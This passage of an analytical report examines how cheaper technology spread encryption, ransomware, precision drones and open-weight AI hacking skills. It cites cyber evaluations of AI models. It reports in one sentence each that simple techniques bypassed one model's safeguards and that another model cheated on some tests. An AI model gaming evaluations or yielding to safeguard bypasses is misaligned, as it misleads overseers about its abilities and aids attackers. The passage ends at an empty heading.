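In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email and files, and people soon copied it to computers abroad. US law then classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it without a licence could be a crime. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in 1996.

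US companies could generally export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Two French graduate students broke one such key in a few days, at no cost, using idle computers at their university. Many Americans ended up with weak encryption too, because companies did not want to make separate versions for home and abroad, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. It would encrypt phone calls with 80-bit keys, and government agencies would hold copies of the keys so the police could listen with legal permission. The keys were long enough by the standards of the 1996 study, but few customers wanted a product the government could unlock. In 1994 Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption without giving the government a usable key.

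The administration then promoted "key recovery", in which a third party would keep a spare key. Many businesses wanted spare keys in case they lost their own, but they objected to the government having a say in who could hold them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

These controls would have worked better if encryption had remained a physical product. Officials can inspect shipments of chips, and the United States also limited exports of fast computers. But one copy of PGP abroad was enough to supply everyone there, and nobody could recall it, just as nobody can recall an AI model's weights after their release. Foreign companies also sold encryption. By the end of 1997, 281 foreign products used DES, compared with 466 American ones.

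EFF published the plans for its machine only on paper, because posting them online might have been a crime under the export rules. Volunteers scanned the book and put it on the internet. The government lifted most of its restrictions on exporting consumer encryption software in 2000.

### What officials feared and what happened

Robert S. Litt, a senior Justice Department official, told Congress that the spread of unbreakable encryption without access for the police was "a serious threat to public safety" (*Summary of Testimony of Robert S. Litt*, 1997). For more than a decade, the federal courts' annual wiretap reports showed little sign of this. In 2000, investigators encountered encryption in 22 wiretaps and read the messages in all of them. They first reported being unable to read encrypted messages in 2012.

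The number of wiretaps in which investigators encountered encryption then rose from 13 in 2015 to 125 in 2016 and about 220 in 2018. Judges authorised almost 3,000 wiretaps in 2018, and investigators failed to read the encrypted messages in about 190 of them.

PGP had been free all along, but the effort required kept most people from using encryption. In 1999 Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with PGP, and only four succeeded. In the mid-2010s Apple and Google began to encrypt phones by default, and WhatsApp turned on encryption for about a billion users, who did not have to learn anything.

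The FBI calls its loss of access "going dark". The wiretap figures probably understate the problem, because investigators have little reason to request a wiretap on an app whose messages they know they cannot read. But the FBI has also exaggerated it. In 2018 the bureau admitted that its count of nearly 7,800 phones it could not unlock was far too high.

Opponents of special access for the police argue that investigators have gained other evidence, such as phone location records, and that criminals and foreign spies could use the same access. An attack discovered in 2024 supports the second point. Hackers linked to China broke into US phone companies and reached systems that handled court-ordered wiretaps. US cybersecurity officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging. The police have lost access to many messages, but the wiretap reports cannot show how many crimes go unsolved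 as a result.

### Encryption as a weapon

Strong encryption also gave criminals a new way to make money. In 1996 Adam Young and Moti Yung described a virus that would encrypt a victim's files and demand a ransom for the key. A cruder extortion program from 1989 locked and unlocked the data with the same key, which experts could extract from the program. Young and Yung's virus used public-key encryption, in which one key locks the data and a different key unlocks it. The virus carried only the locking key, so victims could not extract the unlocking key from it.

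Criminals could get suitable encryption for free in 1996, but ransomware became a big business only after 2013, when a program called CryptoLocker began demanding Bitcoin or prepaid vouchers. A ransomware program from 1989 had told victims to mail payment to an address in Panama. By 2013 criminals could also reach far more victims online, through networks of hijacked computers. Victims paid around $1 billion in ransoms in 2023.

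Ransomware defeated a protection that many organisations had probably never thought about: their files were worthless to a thief. A criminal who encrypts a dentist's appointment book can charge the dentist to restore access, even if nobody else would buy it. Longer keys don't help because the attacker is the one using the strong encryption, so victims need backups that the ransomware cannot reach. Cheap encryption alone did not create this apparently new kind of risk, because criminals also needed an easy way to collect the money.

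### A discovery instead of a lower price

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public.

Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codebreaking agency, had urged operators of classified and military systems to replace their public-key encryption faster. It told them to look for 256-bit elliptic curves, a type of public-key cryptography that much of the web uses, but still accepted 384-bit curves and an older method, RSA, as temporary measures. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from this guidance that the weaknesses affect 256-bit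 curves. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified 384-bit curves and RSA.

The best previously known public attack on a 256-bit curve took about 2^128 steps, more than any government could pay for. If Valsorda is right, the new attack is a new capability rather than a cheaper version of a known one. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, raises the possibility that the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, in which case the capability would be new to everyone except the NSA. The attack may also become cheaper. US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", which Valsorda thinks could mean that few organisations can currently afford the attack.

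Longer keys are a less reliable defence against the discovery of a faster attack. Suppose a shortcut reduces the work of breaking a 256-bit curve from 2^128 steps to 2^64, and the exponent still grows in proportion to the key length. Doubling the key length would bring the work back to 2^128 steps. But if the work grew only with the cube of the key length, doubling the length would make the attack eight times harder, and no practical key would be long enough. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes the guidance as a sign that longer curves are still secure. Valsorda considers them only a stopgap, because attacks tend to improve.

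The lasting solution is to switch to algorithms based on different mathematics. The US government published standards for these in 2024, mainly to protect against future quantum computers, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses do not affect them. The standards could still have undiscovered flaws. A few days before the announcement, Anthropic published a separate theoretical result that made it "somewhat less confident" in the standards' underlying mathematics over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Organisations therefore also need systems that let them easily replace one algorithm with another.

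Defenders also get less warning. Blaze and colleagues could estimate how many bits of key length 20 years of cheaper computing would cancel out, but nobody can forecast a mathematical discovery that way. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their target for finishing the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Soghoian warns that a rushed replacement across the whole economy would cost far more than a planned one and could cause outages.

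Secrecy is also more useful here. EFF could publish its plans without revealing a new method, because cryptographers had understood the attack for 20 years. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding theirs to give defenders time, although other researchers may find the same weaknesses. But as a result, most defenders do not know exactly what they need to replace.

Old equipment and recorded messages remain a problem no matter how the attack became possible. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA warned that some organisations may face "costly hardware replacement" and that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. SMBlog notes that the NSA has secrets to protect for 75 years or more, while few people will care by then who can read their Amazon purchase history.

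## Drones and cheap precision attack

A missile that shoots down a drone can cost a hundred times as much as the drone. Remote precision attack itself is old. In 1944, US Navy crews in the Pacific steered unmanned aircraft filled with explosives into Japanese positions, guided by television pictures sent from the aircraft's nose. American planes hit bridges in Vietnam with laser-guided bombs in 1972, and the United States began firing missiles from Predator drones in 2001. For decades, only a few states could afford to hit a particular vehicle or building from far away.

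### What consumer electronics did to the price

A drone with four rotors tips over unless a computer corrects the speed of each motor hundreds of times a second. The computer needs sensors that measure rotation and acceleration. To find a target, the drone also needs a camera and a radio, or a satellite navigation receiver. Smartphone makers bought such parts by the billion, which made them small and cheap. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, published by the US Army War College, attributes today's cheap precision strikes to a sharp fall in the cost and weight of computing.

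This produced two kinds of cheap weapon. A one-way attack drone is a small pilotless aircraft that flies to set coordinates and explodes there. The best known is Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia now also builds. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is much smaller, and its pilot steers it into the target using goggles that show its camera feed.

| Weapon | Price | Range | Explosive payload |
|---|---|---|---|
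| Tomahawk cruise missile | $3.5 million | about 1,600 km | about 450 kg |
| Shahed-136 | $35,000 | about 2,000 km | 40–50 kg |
| FPV drone | $400 | 10–20 km | 1–2 kg |

*Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* gives the missile's price, and *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* gives the Shahed's. Both are from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington. The FPV price is for a drone that destroyed a $19 million Russian helicopter, as Chiu (2026) reports in *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*.

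One Tomahawk costs as much as 100 Shaheds or 8,750 FPV drones, but the three weapons do different jobs. On CSIS's figures, Russia pays about $450 per pound of payload that a Kh-22 missile delivers to a target, and about $3,200 per pound for a Shahed. Drones therefore made small strikes cheap, but missiles are still the cheaper way to deliver a lot of explosive. A fairer comparison for the FPV drone is an infantry anti-tank missile such as the American Javelin, which costs over $100,000, at least 250 times as much as the drone.

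The Shahed's price has also fallen, though nobody outside Russia and Iran knows by how much. According to UNITED24 Media, leaked documents show that Russia at first paid Iran over $370,000 for each one, and Ukrainian intelligence later estimated that each cost about $70,000 to make at a Russian factory. The first figure is a selling price and the second a production cost, so the real fall was probably smaller than the figures suggest. CSIS chose $35,000 as the midpoint between the lowest estimates and a commonly cited $50,000, all from early in the war. Phenomenal World (2026) criticizes dozens of articles for repeating such figures with no scrutiny of where they come from.

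### From Mosul to the Ukrainian front

Armed groups thought of using drones long before they could easily buy them. The cult Aum Shinrikyo considered using one to spread sarin in the 1990s, according to Defense One's *The Drones of ISIS* (2017). In October 2016 Islamic State, which then held the Iraqi city of Mosul, killed two Kurdish soldiers with a bomb hidden in a drone they were examining. Three months later it released a video in which modified hobby drones dropped munitions fairly accurately, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy. The Washington Times (2017) identified one model in the group's footage that sold online for about $180, although that price probably covered little more than the airframe.

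At the peak in February 2017, Islamic State flew 10 to 15 drones a day against Iraqi troops in Mosul, according to US military spokesman John Dorrian. The United States and its allies rushed counter-drone equipment to the city, and the number soon fell to one or two a day, mainly for observation. Iraqi forces also began using small drones. Up to this point, events fit the sceptic's account well, since a cheap weapon caused a nuisance and the defenders adjusted within months.

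Ukraine then made such drones its main weapon. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country was producing 10 million drones of all types a year and aimed to reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Ukraine was expected to make 6 to 7 million FPV drones that year (Zakharchenko, 2026, *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production*). By November the estimate had risen to 8 to 9 million (RBC-Ukraine, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). At $400 each, 8 million would cost $3.2 billion, about the price of 900 Tomahawks.

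Ukrainian drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and 25 October 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026). The ministry says it has video of every hit, but it is counting its own side's successes, and units earn points toward more equipment for each hit. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said drones accounted for 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Their share of casualties may differ. In early 2025 the Ukrainian legislator Roman Kostenko put it at about 70 percent for both armies.

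Most of these drones miss, break or lose their signal. If Ukraine used FPV drones at a steady rate of 8.5 million a year, that was about 23 for each Russian soldier it killed or wounded. This ratio is rough, because many FPV drones attack vehicles, and other types of drone caused some of the casualties. Still, 23 FPV drones cost about $9,000, far less than a single anti-tank missile.

### Air bases, airports and cartels

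On 1 June 2025, in an operation known as Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service used 117 small drones to attack several Russian air bases, one of them more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Agents had hidden the drones in wooden cabins on trucks, and unwitting drivers took them close to the bases. Tsiporah Fried of the Hudson Institute describes first-person-view (FPV) drones as central to the operation. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated about 20, of which perhaps 10 were beyond repair. Even by the US estimate, the damage far exceeded the price of the drones. But the operation also required a year and a half of preparation and a spy network inside Russia, so the drones were a small part of its total cost.

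Criminals have used simpler methods. The Mexican army counted 5 attacks by cartels with bomb-dropping drones in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first seven and a half months of 2023. Stratfor's *Beyond the Buzz* (2017) predicted that Islamic State's technique would be hard to repeat outside the group's core territory. The prediction was wrong about Mexico, where the cartels also hold territory and have money and workshops. It has been more accurate for cities in Europe and North America, where attackers have rarely used armed drones.

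A drone can shut down an airport without carrying a bomb. In December 2018, reports of drones near the runway closed London's Gatwick Airport for more than 30 hours in total and disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 people. Police never found a culprit, and a senior officer admitted that there might not have been a drone. Copenhagen Airport closed for about four hours in September 2025 after similar sightings. Once anyone can own a drone, an airport has to take every plausible report seriously, so a false alarm can disrupt flights as much as a real drone.

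### Why missile controls did not apply

In 1987 seven industrial democracies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement to limit exports of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Under its strictest rules, members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The founders chose 500 kg because a simple nuclear warhead weighs about that much.

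The Missile Technology Control Regime places its strictest export controls on missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. An FPV drone that carries 2 kg for 20 km is far below both limits. A Shahed can fly more than six times the range limit but carries only about a tenth of the payload limit, so it comes under looser rules that let each government decide case by case. Iran, which makes the Shahed, is not a member and has not agreed to either set of rules. The limits made sense when a missile needed a heavy warhead to justify its price, but a $400 weapon can be useful with one or two kilograms of explosive.

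Lower limits would probably not have helped much, because the parts are ordinary goods. CSIS cites a study that linked over 80 percent of the critical circuit boards and guidance systems in Shaheds to Western suppliers, often through firms that evade sanctions. The design has also spread to Yemen's Houthi rebels, who used Shahed-type drones against Saudi Arabia in 2019, and to the United States, which has since copied the weapon, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*.

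### The cost of shooting drones down

Ukraine at first fired Patriots, its best air defence missiles, at Shahed drones. The defence analyst Kelly Grieco told Middle East Eye that this was "simply not sustainable", because the missiles were expensive and scarce. A Patriot costs $4 million, as much as 114 Shaheds.

This ratio can mislead because it leaves out the value of what the drone would destroy. Firing a $4 million missile makes financial sense if it saves a $50 million radar. The supply of missiles limits the defender more than their cost does. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched 2,500 drones at Ukraine in one week of May 2026. Firing one Patriot missile at each would have cost $10 billion and used more than twice the US stock remaining in July, which CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* put at under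 1,000.

Drones made up 71 percent of recorded Iranian strikes on Gulf states in the first week of March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran (CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*). The research institute Bruegel says Gulf states fired hundreds of Patriots at Shahed drones, but CSIS says they generally saved Patriots for missiles and used helicopters, planes and short-range weapons against drones. The US stock of Patriots fell by about 65 percent between February and July, according to ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026). But Iran also launched hundreds of ballistic missiles, and there are few alternatives to the Patriot for stopping those, so this figure does not measure how many Patriots were used against drones.

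Ukraine now also uses a cheaper weapon against Shaheds, small interceptor drones. CSIS reports that they cost $2,000 to $4,000 each and, according to Ukrainian officials, succeed over 60 percent of the time. At $3,000 and 60 percent, each Shahed brought down costs about $5,000 in interceptors, a seventh of the Shahed's own price. This figure excludes radar, software and trained crews, but it reverses the cost ratio that made Patriots unaffordable. Ukraine built over 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025.

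Attackers also pay for the drones that don't reach their targets. CSIS found that about one Shahed in ten reached its target up to the end of 2024, so at about $35,000 per drone, each successful strike cost Russia about $350,000. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* reports 886 hits from 5,131 launches in December 2025, or 17 percent. If the price per drone had stayed the same, each hit would have cost about $200,000.

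The advantage then shifted twice in a year. Harasym and colleagues describe how interceptor drones gave the defence an advantage in the spring of 2026. Russia replied with faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that got through rose. By December Ukraine was shooting down 80 percent of the jet-powered drones, though its commander-in-chief called the other 20 percent "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). A jet engine probably makes a drone more expensive, so Russia may have had to pay more per drone to get past the new defence.

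### Whether a lower price was enough

The basic idea was not new, since the Navy's drones of 1944 already had a camera, a radio link and an explosive charge. But without the low price, Ukraine could not have afforded precision weapons by the million, however much its tactics improved. Eight million guided missiles at $100,000 each would cost $800 billion, about four times what Ukraine's economy produces in a year.

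But a low price was not enough. Hobby drones were already cheap in 2017, when Islamic State managed only 10 to 15 flights a day and jammers and other defences soon stopped most of them. Even flights on that scale took administration, and Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Perspectives Examines New Documents on Islamic State Drone Program* describes 21 internal documents about how the group ran the programme. Ukraine added factories, pilot schools and software that combines reports from many sensors into one map, so that pilots know where to fly.

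Both armies also kept changing their drones in response to each other. In February 2024 the research organisation CNAS (2024) called electronic warfare, such as radio jamming, the most effective way to stop them. Later that year pilots began controlling FPV drones through long, thin fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect. This technique was new, or at least revived from older missiles, and it restored an ability that jamming had taken away.

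The drone war depended on both a lower price and years of learning, which are hard to separate. Mass production cut the price, and the low price let pilots practise on real targets and lose thousands of drones while they learned. An army with only a few hundred guided missiles could not have lost that many while learning.

### Open technology and the limits of drones

In *Power to the People* (2020), the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that ordinary people are gaining access to means of violence that states used to monopolise. She contrasts closed technologies such as nuclear weapons, which states control tightly, with open ones such as dynamite and, today, drones. Armed groups adopt open technologies that are cheap, versatile and easy to use and carry. Deborah Avant, reviewing the book in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), objects that the same features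 make a technology useful to everyone else. Avant also thinks Cronin pays too little attention to states that use new technology for harm.

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) dispute the common claims that drones favour the attacker, let weak forces match strong ones, and make close combat obsolete. They argue that air warfare since the 1960s has been a contest between hiding and finding, in which anything the enemy can detect is likely to be shot down. Drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and they need skilled crews and expensive support. They found support for this argument in the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, but studied only large drones (over 600 kg), such as Turkey's TB2.

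Their argument has held up well for those drones. A Ukrainian pilot quoted by Lawfare gave a large American model a 90 percent chance of being shot down by Russian air defences. Small drones have not clearly favoured the attacker either. Russia used to attack in groups of 30 to 50 soldiers, but RBC-Ukraine reports that the number of drones forced it to stop. Infantry still have to take and hold ground. War Room (2026), another Army War College publication, extends the argument to the whole war, noting that Ukraine's lead in drones brought no decisive advantage because Russia built its own.

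The claim about skilled crews and expensive support fits small drones less well. Islamic State and the Mexican cartels had no air force or satellites, yet both carried out precise attacks from the air, as Cronin's theory predicts. But states with factories have gained far more from cheap drones than any armed group has. Cronin's account therefore better explains who can now carry out a precise attack, and Calcara and colleagues better explain why this ability seldom wins a war.

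### The protections that failed

Soldiers used to have some protection from guided weapons because no army would spend a $100,000 missile on one person. With drones, an attempt costs $400, so an army can hunt individuals, and being a low-value target no longer protects them. Cheap phishing exposes people with small savings in the same way. Russian military bloggers estimate that soldiers survive for an average of 20 to 35 minutes on some parts of the front, according to CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones*.

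Rich countries also relied on their enemies' lack of aircraft. By the usual count, no enemy aircraft killed an American soldier on the ground from 1953 until January 2024, when a militia's one-way attack drone killed three at a base in Jordan. A larger air force would not have prevented this, because the militia had no air base or planes to destroy, only drones it could launch from almost anywhere.

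Air defence built around expensive missiles failed because of its cost. Patriots can still shoot down Shahed drones, but nobody will pay for thousands of Patriots a week. Interceptor drones have restored much of the protection in Ukraine, which supports the sceptics' view that societies adapt. But Ukraine adapted by replacing expensive missiles with a cheap defence, and countries that still have only the missiles remain exposed. Attacks can also grow faster than Patriots can be delivered. Russia's use of jet-powered drones quadrupled in a month, while a new Patriot takes about three and a half years from contract to delivery.

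## How quickly AI capabilities reach ordinary hardware

The price of using an AI model falls fast enough to measure from one year to the next, whereas cheap drones took decades to arrive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, fell by a factor of about five to ten a year for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. At those rates, a job that costs $100 today would cost between $1 and $4 in two years.

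Prices fall because chip makers sell more computing per dollar, researchers find ways to get the same answers with less computing, and companies accept lower profits when rivals undercut them. To separate these causes, the paper looked only at open-weight models. Any company can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. After dividing out the falling price of hardware, the paper attributed a factor of about three a year to better algorithms. If hardware improves at the rate Pilz and colleagues reported, doubling every two years, it adds a factor of 1.4 a year. Together these make about 4.2, which leaves a factor of roughly 1.2 to 2.4 for competition and anything else. People who run a model at home don't pay a provider's profit margin, so their costs probably fall more slowly than advertised prices.

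### What fits on one graphics card

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how large a model a person could run on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500. To run at good speed, the whole model has to fit in the card's memory, about 30 gigabytes. Epoch AI set aside 2 gigabytes for other software and 6.6 for the model's working memory during an exchange of about 8,000 tokens. At roughly 4 bits per parameter, the remaining memory could hold about 40 billion parameters, up from about 27 billion on the previous top card.

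Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the best scores of models that fit on such a card and another to the best scores of any model. The lag is the average distance between the two lines.

| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Hard science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Several tests combined, including the two above | 6.3 months |
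| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

For example, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG scored 74 percent on the science questions in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent in December 2024. The lag was longest for users' preferences, but home models were also improving faster than the leading models on that measure, by 125 points a year compared with 80.

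The limit of 40 billion parameters is too high for long tasks. Models that reason step by step before answering can produce 20,000 tokens at a time. That would raise the working memory to about 15 gigabytes and leave room for only about 25 billion parameters. People can run larger models by keeping part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a newer comparison. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, an Alibaba model with 35 billion parameters, released that February, scored 144.9, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which was released less than seven months earlier. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored higher than both, at 147.3, so the Alibaba model was about ten months behind the frontier. The Alibaba model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 141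 to 151. Epoch AI also used results from a hosted version, which did not have to be compressed to fit on a graphics card.

Laptops can now run models of similar size at a modest speed, as Willison's tests of a 27-billion-parameter model showed. Phones need much smaller models. In August 2025 the Chinese company Tencent released a model with about 4 billion parameters, which would take up a little over 2 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. It scored 61 percent on the science questions, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini 11 months earlier. It scored only 52 percent on the broader exam questions, far below Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 17 months earlier. A small model can learn to reason through a problem but has less room to store facts, which may explain the difference. A phone could therefore be about a year behind the frontier for some purposes and much further behind for others.

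### Open-weight models of any size

Without the limit on size, open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of three months since January 2023. The estimate for January to May 2026 was four months, or 8 points on the index.

Epoch AI got the second figure by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This standard is easy to meet, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score.

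Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, illustrates the stricter rule. It scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. The best closed models had scored lower than that until November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind at release. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open-weight model appeared.

### Tests of hacking ability

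General scores may be a poor guide to a particular dangerous capability, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag on hacking directly. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 required one to three years of experience, 19 required three to ten years, and 8 required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

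AISI also used the simulated company network on which Claude Opus 4.5 had averaged 11 of 32 steps. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model for comparison | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
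| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (similar) | 4 |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (similar) | 5 |
| Network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (similar) | Just under 7 |
| Network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Sonnet 4.5 (better) | 7 |

AISI estimated from these results that the lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks at all four levels of difficulty. On the network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. The network results are weaker evidence because AISI has only a few such networks, and none has defenders who respond to the attack.

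The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, only 2.5 times less. If prices generally fell tenfold a year, they would fall by a factor of 2.2 in four months and 2.6 in five. That decline could explain most of GLM-5.2's lower price but very little of DeepSeek's.

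These calculations use the developers' advertised prices, which include whatever profit or discount each company chooses. They leave out tasks that one model solved only some of the time, for which a user would have to pay for several attempts. On the network, 100 million tokens cost $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

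Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3, before the company released the weights. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on the network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

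The joint tests also covered 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent. But the score includes partial credit, and Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The best closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which came much closer to the frontier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which the paper describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and given access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The comparison found that GLM-5.3 was also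 strong at building complete exploits by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits if customers and governments distrust open ones. But Epoch AI's Firefox experiments, in which GLM-5.3 built exploits for about $1,000 each, support the same conclusion. Defenders had a head start of only about four months over people with an open-weight model.

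Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for the same model. On Epoch AI's index of cyber tests, GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The two results are compatible, since a model can be close to Mythos Preview at building exploits and further behind at other kinds of hacking.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, is the most recent comparison. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published the weights in November. On three new simulated networks with stronger security, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, and neither model completed the hardest network. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot said it had deliberately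 reduced the model's offensive abilities, so the lag might otherwise have been shorter.

AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July. The risk has still grown, because the closed models of June 2026 were much better at hacking than those of late 2025. If the lag stays at five months, anything the leading models can do becomes available to everyone five months later, however dangerous it is.

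### Why the estimates differ

Developers can train a model to do well on public benchmarks without making it equally good at other work. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, and found that the public ones understated open models' lag by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the real lag would be nearly eight. Epoch AI thinks developers of small models that people run at home are more likely to optimise for particular tests, so public benchmarks may overstate those models' abilities even more.

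Training for a specific skill can also close one gap and leave others open. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on practice hacking tasks, and the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a public test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It outscored Anthropic's Fable 5, so on that test alone the lag had disappeared. Even a high score can mislead, though, and Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model broke the rules in some tests run by the security company Irregular.

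Leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, so researchers cannot compare open-weight models with the true frontier. Estimates of the lag based on released models are therefore likely to be too short. They also depend on which start and end dates are chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hosted service launched four months after Mythos 5, and its weights were released a month later.

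The lag also depends on the type of task. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models interpreted photos of half-built IKEA furniture. In AISI's July study, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on the network. A small difference in reliability may matter more in a long task, because each step depends on the ones before. A model that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time would complete 32 steps in a row about 72 percent of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time would do so about 19 percent of the time.

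Yet cyber skills do not always lag furthest. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall. Kimi K3 was further behind on cyber than overall. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the cause. If Moonshot trained the model partly on answers from Claude, those answers would have included few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests. This account of Moonshot's training is speculative, but if it is correct, safeguards on a closed model can also slow the spread of the skills they cover.

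Finally, a test result depends on how hard the testers try. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates each model by how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks the model completes half the time. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 3.1 hours, which rose to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens. Giving one model a larger token budget than another could therefore create or hide a lag of many months. AISI gave the models it tested equal budgets but did not look for the best way to use each open-weight model, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Outside companies that host open-weight models can also run them badly, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

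### Open weights that need a server

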